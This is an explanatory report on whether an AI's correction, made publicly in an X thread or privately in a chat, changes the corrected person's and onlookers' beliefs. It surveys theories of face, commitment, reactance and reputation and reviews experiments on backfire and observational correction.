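# Public and Private Correction by AI: Effects on Belief

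## What counts as public and private correction by an AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write text. People use them to check facts, and the answer sometimes contradicts what a person believed or had told others. Such a correction is private if only that person sees it, as in a chat window or direct message, and public if other people can see it too. Most AI assistants still work in private. Public correction by AI is newer, and X, the social network formerly called Twitter, began letting users call Grok into conversations that anyone can read in 2025. It is unclear whether an audience makes a correction work better or worse. Onlookers might shame a person into accepting the facts or into defending the original claim more firmly, and the same reply might affect that person and the onlookers differently.

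In a hypothetical public correction, Dana posts on X that violent crime in her city doubled last year, when police figures show a small fall. Marcus replies "@grok is this true?", which is the stock wording for such requests according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Grok replies in the thread that the claim is false and gives the police figures. Dana and Marcus read the reply, as does anyone else who opens the thread. The correction would be private if Marcus had never noticed the post and Dana had asked a chatbot on her own whether violent crime doubled. She would get the same answer and figures, but nobody else would know she had asked.

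A user summons Grok by writing its handle in a post or reply, and the answer appears in the same thread (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, *Asking Grok*, 2026). X made this free to all its users in March 2025, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Deepfake Watch's *Grok Your Facts?* notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, has a bot that responds to @AskPerplexity in the same way.

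An AI's reply may be wrong. DFRLab, a research lab that investigates online manipulation, found that Grok was inconsistent during the first days of the 2025 war between Israel and Iran and had particular trouble telling whether footage was AI-generated. So "correction" has to mean contradicting a claim, whether or not the contradiction is accurate.

### The corrected person, the requester and the onlookers

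Dana is the corrected person, whose claim the reply contradicts. Marcus is the requester, the user who asks the AI to check a claim. Everybody else who reads the exchange is an onlooker. Research on people correcting each other could leave out the requester. *Dynamics of social corrections to peers sharing COVID-19 misinformation on WhatsApp*, for instance, starts with users who witness, experience or perform a correction. Marcus doesn't quite fit any of these groups, because he prompted a correction that he didn't write, and he may not have known whether the AI would support or contradict the claim.

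Marcus's motives matter because Dana and the onlookers can guess at them. The prompts that Bobek and colleagues collected include "Is this true?", "Who is right?" and "Define woke for this idiot". The first could come from someone who wants to know, but the last is an insult, and its target may take even a sober answer as part of it. Marcus's reputation is also at risk. Bobek and colleagues raise the possibility that relying on AI in public hurts people's reputations, and Marcus would have looked foolish if Grok had confirmed Dana's number.

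The same reply can affect readers differently. Dana publicly backed the claim, so agreeing with Grok means admitting a mistake in front of people she knows. Marcus was asking a question and may have been ready to accept either answer. An onlooker may have only just seen the claim and have no stake in it, or may share Dana's politics and feel attacked on her behalf. Onlookers also respond to corrections, including wrong ones. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports experiments in the UK, Italy and Germany in which a corrective comment lowered the perceived accuracy of false news posts, and also of true posts that the comment wrongly flagged as false.

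When Dana asks the chatbot alone, she is both the person who asks and the person corrected, and there are no onlookers. It would be an in-between case if Marcus had pasted Dana's post into ChatGPT instead of tagging Grok. Nobody would have corrected Dana, and Marcus would be roughly an onlooker who requested the fact-check himself. Survey participants who read an AI's verdict on a headline are in much the same position, since they judge a claim that somebody else made. Their responses are decent evidence about onlookers but weaker evidence about people who, like Dana, are corrected on their own claims.

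### Belief, retraction, later behaviour and trust

A correction can change what Dana privately believes, what she says in public, what she posts in the following weeks, and how much she trusts Grok. These effects don't always occur together, so one can't be safely inferred from another.

Retraction means that Dana deletes or withdraws her claim. She might delete her post because unpleasant replies are piling up, but still think that crime doubled. From outside, this looks the same as a change of mind. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) faced this limit in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*. They sent public corrections on Twitter, from automated accounts that looked human, to people who had shared false political articles. They counted deletions as positive engagement, along with likes and reposts of the correction and replies that crowdworkers classed as "belief updating",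 a label that describes the wording of the reply. They didn't ask users what they believed, so the measure is good evidence of public conduct but only weak evidence of private belief.

People can also change their minds without publicly changing what they said. Dana might accept the police figures, not want to discuss them, and leave the post up. Martel and colleagues note that survey experiments generally find that corrections make beliefs more accurate, while an observational study of Twitter found that users ignored 73% of the corrections other users sent them. Both findings can be true, because a user who doesn't respond may have changed their mind, kept their view, or never opened the notification.

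Beliefs predict behaviour only weakly. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, report an average correlation of 0.17 across meta-analyses, which means that belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in behaviour. For example, accuracy prompts, which remind people to consider whether news is true, help them tell true from false but do little to stop them sharing what is false. In their account, a belief guides action when the person has an action in mind, can get from the belief to the action in a few steps of reasoning, and still remembers the connection. Getting from "This vaccine has severe side effects" to refusing the vaccine takes one short step, while getting from "Drug companies fabricated the pandemic" to any particular action takes several more. Beliefs about the outcomes of an action correlate with behaviour at about 0.30 on average, and beliefs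 only that something exists or happened at about 0.12. Dana's statistic looks more like the second kind, so she could stop believing it and still post exactly as before.

Behaviour can also change without a change in belief. Lee and Albarracín list changes in social norms among the interventions suited to changing behaviour directly. If Dana's friends start to frown on unsourced crime statistics, she may stop posting them whether or not she believes them. Martel and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who had received a correction went on to share more slanted and more toxic content. That result concerns what users shared, and doesn't show whether anyone came to believe the original falsehood more.

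In at least one experiment, trust and belief responded differently to who made the correction. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot told participants something false, and then the chatbot itself, an expert or a webpage corrected it. Belief in the error fell by about the same amount in all three groups (*p* = .64 for the difference), but the chatbot kept more of its credibility when it corrected itself. With only about a hundred participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in belief. The mistake was also the chatbot's own, which is a gentler situation than Dana's.

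### Backfire, backlash and no effect

Backfire is when a correction leaves someone believing the false claim more strongly than she would have without it. Fact-checkers have worried about it for years, but Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the backfire effect*, concluded from the literature that it is not a robust phenomenon. Backlash is a hostile or defiant response, whatever happens to the belief. If Dana calls Grok propaganda and tells Marcus to get a life, that is backlash, even if she quietly lowers her estimate of the crime rate. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, use "backlash" for opinions that move against the evidence, which is backfire as defined here.

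A correction can also have no effect, meaning that people believe the claim about as much as they would have without it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested an LLM from an earlier generation. The LLM correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. In a later survey experiment, reported in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. The earlier null result is therefore limited evidence about AI correction in general.

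### How researchers measure a change of belief

The usual instrument is a rating. Participants say how true they think a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 10, often once before the correction and once after. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average. The result is Cohen's *d*:

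$$d = \frac{\text{mean without correction} - \text{mean with correction}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the corrected group rates Dana's claim at 50 out of 100 on average, the uncorrected group rates it at 60, and the standard deviation is 25, then *d* is 0.4. If the standard deviation were 20, the same ten-point difference would give a *d* of 0.5. A larger *d* can therefore result from less variation in people's ratings as well as from a more persuasive correction.

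Individual ratings are noisy, which can make corrections appear to backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, had people rate 21 false statements on a 0–10 scale, twice, three weeks apart. In their first experiment, with 388 participants, about 13% of the people who had read a correction raised their rating of a given statement by two points or more, compared with 24% of those who had read no correction. Part of the rise comes from familiarity, since people tend to believe statements they have met before, and part comes from unstable answers. The statements with the least consistent ratings in the uncorrected group showed the most apparent backfire in the corrected group. Overall, the corrections worked well. Three weeks later, belief was more than one standard deviation below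 the uncorrected group's first ratings. The first experiment recruited its two groups in separate phases, which is a weakness, but the second assigned people at random and found the same pattern.

The case for random assignment is easiest to see with one person. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the rating that person *i* would give after a correction and $Y_i(0)$ for the rating she would give without one. The effect on her is

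$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0),$$

and for a false claim, backfire means that $\tau_i$ is above zero. Dana either reads the correction or she doesn't, so no one can ever observe both terms. If chance decides who reads it, though, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and the difference between their means estimates the average of $\tau_i$. Guess and Coppock point out that the inference is lopsided. If the average effect goes the wrong way, some people must have backfired. If it goes the right way, some people may still have backfired unseen. Suppose nine people drop ten points each and a tenth rises by twenty. The average is a fall of seven, and the correction looks like a success. Researchers can look separately at the subgroups most likely to resist, or check whether the correction has widened the spread of ratings, but neither check is conclusive.

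To measure the effect of an audience, researchers have to assign public or private correction at random. On X, even who gets a correction isn't random, because Marcus picks which posts to challenge. Comparing posts that drew a Grok reply with posts that didn't therefore mixes the effect of the reply with the effect of whatever made him choose those posts. Losing participants after random assignment can also bias the comparison. In the Twitter experiment by Martel and colleagues, corrections failed to reach 18% of users in one condition and only 4 to 6% in the others, probably in large part because people had blocked an account from the opposing party when it followed them. The users who remained were no longer a fair sample of those who started.

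### What changes along with the audience

Moving a correction from a private chat to a public thread adds readers, and it usually alters several other things in the same stroke.

| | Dana asks a chatbot alone | Grok replies under Dana's post |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Dana | Dana, the requester, anyone who opens the thread |
| Who asked for the check | Dana | Usually someone else |
| What Dana has already said | Perhaps nothing | The claim, under her own name |
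| Length of the exchange | As many rounds as she likes | Often a single short reply |
| Answering back | Easy, and unseen | Possible, but in front of readers |
| The AI's set-up | That of the chat assistant | That of the bot on X |

A public reply is one that others can read, though on X few people besides the requester usually do. The reply can affect only the onlookers who read it. Dana may be affected more by the audience she imagines than by the actual one, and she might picture all her followers watching when almost none of them are.

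Being able to answer back probably matters more than its place in the table suggests. In a private chat, Dana can object that the police changed how they record assaults, get a response to that point, and object again. She can try the same in public, but each further objection is another post that others may see, and the bot may stop responding. When X introduced tagging Grok in posts, users were supposed to be able to continue the conversation without tagging it again, but heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reports a test from 7 March 2025 in which a follow-up request got no response.

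The public and private versions of an AI may be different systems with the same name. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, publishes prompts, the instructions that shape a chatbot's replies, for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. Renault and colleagues compared verdicts on 100 posts and found that the bot on X agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that developers use through its programming interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Private corrections could therefore be more effective just because they are more often right.

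Public and private corrections can also differ in tone. Bobek and colleagues describe Grok in public threads as having a deliberately humorous persona, and a joke mocking Dana differs from a dry paragraph of police figures. *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against participants' deeply held positions, and found that attitudes hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. If public replies are snider than private ones, some of the apparent effect of an audience would actually be an effect of rudeness.

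If a long private conversation with a chatbot lowers belief more than a one-line public reply on X does, the difference may have nothing to do with the audience. To isolate the audience's effect, an experiment would need to randomly assign whether anyone else can see the AI's reply. The person's claim, the requester, the AI, its reply, and the person's chance to respond would all have to stay the same.

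## Why an audience might help or hurt: theories of face, commitment and reputation

Most theories about being wrong in front of other people predate chatbots by decades, and their predictions conflict. Several predict that onlookers will make someone who is corrected more stubborn, while the reputation account predicts that onlookers will make that person more willing to concede. The predictions differ partly because some of the theories explain what people say in front of others, while some explain what people continue to believe.

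### Face and politeness

The sociologist Goffman's 1955 essay on "face-work", reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967), defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in dealing with others. By posting a crime statistic under her own name, Dana claims to be someone who knows what is going on in her city. Grok's reply contradicts both the statistic and that image of her. Goffman expected people in this position to feel ashamed, partly because the moment is awkward and partly because of what it might do to their reputation.

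The usual repair has four moves. Someone challenges the offence, the offender offers an excuse or apology, the others accept it, and the offender thanks them. In Dana's thread, Marcus's tag and Grok's reply are the challenge. Dana could answer that she misread a chart, and if people reply that it happens to everyone, she loses little face. She could also refuse and repeat the claim. Letting it go would then make the challengers look weak, so they tend to retaliate or leave angrily.

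A private correction lets Dana avoid the challenge. Goffman noticed that people often let an offender raise the matter herself, and that a hint can warn her without causing an incident. A chatbot's answer in a private window works much like a hint, since Dana can then post a correction as though she had caught the error on her own. Goffman also thought that people can criticize themselves voluntarily with little harm to their face, but that being forced to say the same words seriously threatens it.

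Some people use face-work to score points, and Goffman wrote that for them an audience is "almost a necessity". They risk looking foolish if the other person has a good comeback. If Marcus has kinder motives, he might be using Grok as a go-between, an old way of handling delicate matters. Goffman wrote that onlookers generally dislike watching someone lose face, and they may make excuses for Dana. He also thought that these pressures were weaker in writing than in conversation, and that people can put up with humiliation, or bluster freely, in front of strangers they'll never deal with again. Five colleagues in the thread should therefore matter more to Dana than five hundred strangers.

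Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, used face to explain how people phrase things. They distinguished positive face, the wish for other people's approval, from negative face, the wish to act without interference. "That figure is false" threatens Dana's positive face, and "you should delete this" threatens her negative face. The weight of a threat is a sum:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

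Here *D* is the social distance between speaker *S* and hearer *H*, *P* is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* is how much the act *x* imposes on the hearer in their culture. The greater the threat, the more the speaker should soften the wording, and beyond some point it is wiser to hint or say nothing.

As an invented example, suppose each term runs from 1 to 5. Grok is a stranger to Dana (*D* = 4), and she has almost no power over it (*P* = 1). If the imposition (*R*) is 2 when Grok contradicts her in private and 4 when it does so in public, the weights are 7 and 9. The formula has no term for onlookers, so they can affect the weight only through *R*. It also predicts how carefully a considerate speaker would phrase the correction, not how much the correction hurts. But Grok's phrasing depends on its training and prompts, so it may deliver a weight-9 correction as a joke.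 Dimitrova-Galaczi points out in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that researchers still lack an agreed definition of politeness, partly because what counts as polite varies between languages.

### Having already taken a position

Dana has posted her claim, which may make it harder to give up. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) tested the effect of such commitments in an experiment with 101 students. The students had to say which of three lines matched another in length, a task borrowed from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Three accomplices gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. Each student did the series twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, and so had 24 chances to copy an error. Some sat with the accomplices, while others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons,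 and saw lights that supposedly showed other students' answers.

The researchers also varied what students did before learning the others' answers. Some wrote nothing. Some wrote their judgement on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, some signed a sheet that they knew the experimenter would collect, and some used a pad that they wiped after every trial. The average numbers of copied errors were:

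| | Wrote nothing | Erasable pad | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | not tested | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

Writing an answer down made students much less willing to abandon it. Signing the sheet added nothing, which doesn't fit well with the idea that public commitments bind people more tightly than private ones. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that writing in ink on paper felt public to students even when nobody would collect the sheet. Writing on an erasable pad had a weaker effect, which fits this explanation, but it's still a guess, and each group had only 11 to 13 students.

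In the experiment, commitment helped people stick to a correct answer when the majority was wrong, but the same stubbornness would lead Dana to stick to a mistake. Her resistance would also depend on what she has already said, regardless of who sees the correction. She would show the same resistance to a direct message about a post that is still up as to a public reply, but not to a private chat about a rumour she has never repeated.

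An audience's effect may also depend on who is in it. In another condition, Deutsch and Gerard told 15 anonymous students that they belonged to a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students copied 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as the anonymous students without a group, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. If Dana's followers share her politics and her view of crime, loyalty to them could easily outweigh a correction from Grok.

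### Reactance to being told

Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, holds that people value the freedom to choose what they do and think. They feel an urge to restore that freedom when someone threatens it, perhaps by doing the forbidden thing or clinging to the opinion under attack. In the experiment that Martel and colleagues cite, the Twitter users who shared more slanted content after a correction may have been doing something like this.

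In *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) expected reactance to weaken persuasion more often than reverse it, because a message can also carry good evidence or come from an expert. They held that a threat provokes more reactance when it implies threats to other freedoms. A public reply might imply that someone will check Dana's next post, which would make it more provoking than a private one. But the evidence for this part of the theory is shaky. Eyres (1974) repeated their method in a master's thesis, and in his main analysis he found neither the predicted movement away from a threatening message nor the predicted increase with the number of freedoms at stake.

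*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, tested reactance to chatbots directly. The study asked 158 people in the US to imagine wanting to do something inadvisable, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each participant told a chatbot about the plan, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a reply of one or two sentences. Depending on the participant's group, the reply was direct ("You should not..."), polite, or phrased as a slip of the tongue that the chatbot then softened. Everyone did this twice, once for a personal choice and once for a social one such as whether to vote.

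On scales from 1 to 7, direct replies caused more anger than polite ones (2.45 against 1.73) and a stronger sense of a threat to freedom (2.75 against 2.00), and they were less persuasive (2.62 against 3.44). Participants also said how the reply had affected their plans. In the direct group, about 52% of answers described no effect and 11% an intention to change, compared with 27% and 33% in the polite group. The slips of the tongue caused about as much anger as the direct replies (2.39) but were somewhat more persuasive (3.00).

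Some of that advantage may have come from content, because the researchers told the model that direct replies needed no reasoning, while polite ones could explain why a salad was a good idea. The scenarios were also imaginary and concerned behaviour, so the study offers little evidence about belief in a false statistic. It does show that a chatbot can provoke reactance with nobody else watching. One participant resisted the advice while still believing it, and wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct".

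### Expecting an audience, or facing one afterwards

Accountability, in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, means expecting to justify your views to somebody. Its effect depends on whether it comes before or after you commit to a position. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted that people who haven't yet taken a position will drift towards the audience's view if they know it, and otherwise will think harder and look for holes in their own reasoning. They expected people who had already committed themselves to spend most of their effort justifying what they had said.

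The experiment had 325 participants give opinions on four policies, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend them to another participant. The researchers described this person as liberal or conservative, or did not mention their politics. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies and half afterwards, and the researchers scored how many considerations they included and how well they connected them. The results supported all three predictions. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, in an earlier study by Tetlock based on a murder trial, accountability made people more open to the evidence only if they knew they would be accountable before they saw it. The US National Academies likewise note that accountability sometimes improves judgement and sometimes makes people defensive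 and more attached to failing decisions.

On this view, the audience for Dana's mistake on X arrives too late, when she has already posted and the natural thing to do is defend the post. If she had expected someone to tag Grok, she might have looked up the police figures first. So the prospect of public correction could do some good even if the corrections themselves make people defensive, and a study of only corrected posts would miss this benefit. But nobody contradicted Tetlock's participants, and policy opinions are easier to defend than a wrong number.

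### The cost of staying wrong

According to the reputation account, Dana wants people to keep trusting her. An error corrected in private does her no social harm, but after a public correction everyone who believes Grok can see that she is wrong. If she leaves the post up, they will conclude that she doesn't care, so backing down may seem less damaging. Goffman's essay includes a version of this account, since he thought people fear losing face partly because others may treat them with less consideration in future.

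The argument works only if the right people believe the correction. Suppose Dana cares about the opinion of *n* onlookers, and a share *q* of them believe Grok. Each believer thinks less of her by *L* if she leaves the claim up and by *A* if she admits the mistake. Each of the others thinks less of her by *B* if she gives in. Admitting an error also costs her *c* in pride, even with nobody watching. She does better by retracting when

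$$n\,[\,q(L-A) - (1-q)B\,] > c.$$

With *L* = 3, *A* = 1 and *B* = 2, the bracket is 0.8 if 70% of the onlookers believe Grok and −0.8 if only 30% do. A bigger audience therefore strengthens whichever pressure already exists, so standing firm becomes more attractive in front of sceptics. The share who believe Grok, *q*, will depend partly on whether onlookers think the AI is politically biased.

This calculation leaves out what Dana believes, and the older theories also allow that someone may retract a claim without changing their mind. Deutsch and Gerard noted that people can say things they disbelieve to meet others' expectations, and Goffman thought much everyday agreement was lip service. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's position and return to their own when the audience leaves. He added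 that some shifts towards an audience are unconscious, so Dana herself may not know whether she has changed her mind.

The same uncertainty applies when people delete their posts that carry a Community Note. Researchers would learn more from asking Dana about the crime rate in confidence some weeks later than from the deletion. By then, her belief might also have changed to match what she said, since Tetlock and colleagues allow that people sometimes come to hold an audience's view privately.

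### Whether the machine or the onlookers do the damage

A correction from a machine could hurt Dana less than one from a person, since many people assume software has no opinion of them to lower. In a World Economic Forum article (2021), a researcher describes asking 170 people to imagine booking a clinic visit for haemorrhoids. Those who imagined a robot receptionist expected less embarrassment than those who imagined a human one. Rutherford (2014), in *Shy patients are more open about their health*, reported similar findings about patients who talked to a "virtual human". Both findings concern disclosing something embarrassing, and neither study involved telling people they were wrong.

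Deutsch and Gerard wrote in 1955 that if a trusted measuring or computing machine contradicted your judgement, you might well change it because you took the machine's answer as evidence, but hardly because of social pressure. On that view, a private chatbot is close to an ideal corrector, because it gives Dana the police figures without involving a person whose approval she could lose.

However, people don't treat machines quite so coolly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a line of research called *Computers Are Social Actors*, which holds that people apply ordinary social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with a computer. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites evidence that people use face-saving moves even with AI-based robots. Robots have no face to save, and neither do chatbots, as *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) points out.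 In a public thread, this puts Dana at a disadvantage because she can't embarrass Grok with a clever comeback. If she wants to win the exchange, her obvious target is Marcus.

The machine's indifference also doesn't help if the hurt comes from other people reading along. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) came close to testing this by keeping the corrector the same and changing what a bystander could hear. A robot taught 40 volunteers some Japanese while a planted bystander sat about two metres away. It then mocked their pronunciation and handwriting in scripted remarks unrelated to their performance. It spoke the remarks aloud to half the volunteers. For the other half, it looked around, turned away from the bystander and showed the same words on its screen instead.

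Embarrassment averaged 3.85 out of 7 when the robot spoke and 2.75 when it used the screen. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 or more, and the result was not statistically significant (*p* = .13). The researchers also alternated volunteers between groups instead of randomising them. Volunteers who knew the bystander reported about a point more embarrassment than those who didn't, which fits Goffman's remark about strangers but is just as uncertain. Some volunteers who got the criticism on screen still complained that the robot was rude, so the insult may well matter as well as the onlooker. The study didn't measure whether anyone believed the criticism.

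Some evidence supports the idea that Dana will picture a larger audience than she has. *Exploring Socially Acceptable 3D Feedback Design for Inclusive Small-Group Conversation* (2026) cites research showing that people overestimate how much others notice them and that drawing attention to people makes them feel more awkward.

### What each theory predicts

The theories were mostly about the person being challenged. The table compares public correction with private correction, and its predictions for requesters and onlookers are based on extending the same reasoning to them.

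| Theory | Corrected person | Requester | Onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-work | More shame and more excuses or defiance; retracts more readily if it can look voluntary | Gains face if the AI agrees with him, loses it if the AI sides with the author | Feels uncomfortable and may make excuses for the author |
| Politeness | Takes more offence, especially at a blunt or joking reply | Avoids some blame by letting the AI do the contradicting | May side with the author if the reply is rude |
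| Commitment | Resists if she has already made the claim, even when the correction is private | Accepts either answer unless he has taken a side | Accepts the correction more easily, unless she has repeated the claim |
| Reactance | Finds the correction less persuasive, and may defy it while believing it | Feels little threat, because he asked | Feels little threat unless the reply also tells her what to think |
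| Accountability | Defends the post, but would have checked more carefully had she expected a challenge | Leans towards his followers' views if he knows them, and thinks harder if he doesn't | Feels no pressure until she joins in |
| Reputation | Retracts if the people she cares about believe the AI, whether or not her own belief changes | Picks claims he expects the AI to reject | Trusts the author less if she leaves a false claim up |

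## Survey experiments on backfire and on watching someone else be corrected

Several of these theories predict that a correction will make people hold their belief more strongly, and a well-known experiment from 2005 seemed to show this. Larger experiments since then have mostly not found this effect. In nearly all of this research, people read a correction on their own and then filled in a survey, so it is good evidence about private belief but not about the effect of an audience. In other experiments, participants saw a social media feed in which users corrected somebody else's post. These onlookers' beliefs usually moved slightly towards what the correction claimed, even when the correction was wrong.

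### The backfire effect

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published the original experiments in 2010. In autumn 2005, they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq, warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the story then described an official report that concluded Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons before the invasion. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before US troops arrived.

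Overall, the correction made no difference. But among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed with the false claim, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler modelled the effect of the correction as a straight line that depended on ideology, scored from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative):

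$$\text{effect on agreement} = 0.24 + 0.36 \times \text{ideology}$$

According to this estimate, the correction lowered a very liberal student's agreement by about 0.8 points and raised a very conservative student's by about 1.3.

Those are large effects, but very few people produced them. If chance split the 33 conservatives about evenly, the doubling comes down to the answers of five or so students. Nyhan and Reifler also tried again in spring 2006, with 197 students, a shorter story and a simpler question, and the line sloped the other way:

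$$\text{effect on agreement} = -0.16 - 0.26 \times \text{ideology}$$

This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, that the Bush administration had stopped using the weapons to justify it, or that the new wording mattered. They did find backfire on another topic in 2006. The share of conservatives who agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue was 36% without a correction and 67% with one. A correction about stem cell research persuaded moderates and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals, the group the researchers had expected to hold that misconception.

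*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) looked for backfire on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including polarized issues where backfire seemed most likely. In an early version with 8,100 people and 36 topics, covered by Poynter (2016), only the correction about weapons in Iraq backfired. Wood and Porter also tried a simpler wording of that correction. Their final paper reports no correction that could trigger backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a significant response on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

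Guess and Coppock found no sign of backfire either in three large survey experiments, two on the online work platform Mechanical Turk and one with a nationally representative sample. The *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* list eight corrections to their article, mostly misprinted numbers, and none changes the conclusion. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen studies up to 2023 that found no consistent effect, and notes that Nyhan and Reifler themselves worked on several of them. In *uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, Nyhan (2024) refers people to his own article, in which he argues that backfire does not explain why political misperceptions last.

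Unreliable measurement probably accounts for some of the early reports of backfire. In two experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, statements that were measured less reliably showed more apparent backfire (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73). Backfire was not related to how important people thought a statement was or how strongly they had believed it beforehand, though both should have mattered if people backfire because they are defending beliefs they care about.

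A correction could also do harm by introducing a false claim to people who had never heard it. This matters for public correction because some of Dana's onlookers will see Grok's reply before they have thought about the crime rate. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2024) tested standalone corrections, which people read without having first seen the false claim, in three experiments with 1,156 people. The corrections did not backfire immediately or after a week. In the third experiment, when people were sceptical of the correction, their open-ended answers showed some backfire but their ratings did not. That result is weak, but it would be worth testing again with an AI that many readers distrust.

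The later experiments refuted the claim that reading a correction usually makes people believe a falsehood more strongly, but they did not test for backlash in front of an audience. Wood and Porter's participants read the corrections alone and told only the researchers what they thought, so they could accept a fact without anyone else seeing them give in. The results therefore don't count against the theories of face, commitment and accountability, which are mostly about people who have something to defend in public.

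### Onlookers and the tone of a correction

The communication researchers Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga study what they call observational correction, which is when people change their minds after watching someone else being corrected. In their basic design, participants scroll through a simulated social media feed in which one post makes a false claim. Some of them, chosen at random, also see replies that correct the post. Everyone then rates the claim, and the difference between the groups' ratings is the effect of the replies on onlookers. In a 2018 experiment, people who saw the correction were less likely to believe that genetically modified mosquitoes had caused the Zika outbreak in Brazil.

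Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, used the design to test whether politeness matters. They recruited 610 people on Mechanical Turk in September 2018 and showed them six tweets, one of which was a meme claiming that pasteurizing milk "kills the nutrients". One group saw the meme with no replies. The other three saw two users contradict it and link to US health agencies. The facts were the same each time, but the tone was neutral, sympathetic ("I know it can be super confusing") or insulting. The insulting replies told the poster not to be stupid and called them an idiot.

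All three versions made people less likely to believe that raw milk is more nutritious than pasteurized milk, with no difference between them. The replies also reduced the belief that raw milk is safe to drink, even though the meme hadn't mentioned safety and only the second reply did. However, each group had only about 150 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between tones smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

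The insults did lead people to rate the original tweet as less civil, even though its wording was the same for everyone. If Grok mocks Dana, onlookers might think Dana was rude too.

Tone may still matter. Bode, Vraga and Tully did not study the person being corrected, but they point out that a sympathetic reply may be easier for that person to take. Cox and colleagues studied people who received advice from a chatbot and found that blunt advice was less persuasive than polite advice. The milk experiment also used fairly mild insults and a topic that few people tie to their identity. Onlookers who share Dana's politics might react differently to an insult aimed at her views on crime.

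### Corrections that are wrong

Corrections help onlookers only if the corrections are right or onlookers can tell when they are wrong. The experiments in the UK, Italy and Germany, in which mistaken comments reduced belief in true news, suggest that onlookers often can't tell. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) is a book-length account of these experiments. In total, 6,621 people each rated nine posts from a pool of 47 on subjects such as health, climate change and technology. The comments came from real social media users and were often very short, such as "Well, this is a blatant lie".

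Where an accurate comment had a significant effect, it lowered the perceived accuracy of a false post by 0.10 to 0.16 on a four-point scale. A mistaken comment lowered the perceived accuracy of a true post by 0.07 to 0.17. The researchers found no significant evidence that the size of the effect depended on whether the post was true. In Germany, some of the true posts displayed the name of a news outlet, and mistaken comments lowered their perceived accuracy too. Vraga and Bode had earlier found the same problem with a single true claim, that tick bites can cause an allergy to red meat. People were less likely to believe it after other users called it false.

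The comments didn't reliably work better when they were made to look more authoritative with over a hundred likes instead of fifteen at most, other critical comments alongside them, or a link to a fact-checking site. The effects also didn't depend on how much people distrusted experts, how well they did on a test of reflective thinking or how easily other users influenced them. Stöckel and colleagues think that people treat a critical comment as a warning sign without thinking about it very deeply, and that it works partly because it is the last thing they read.

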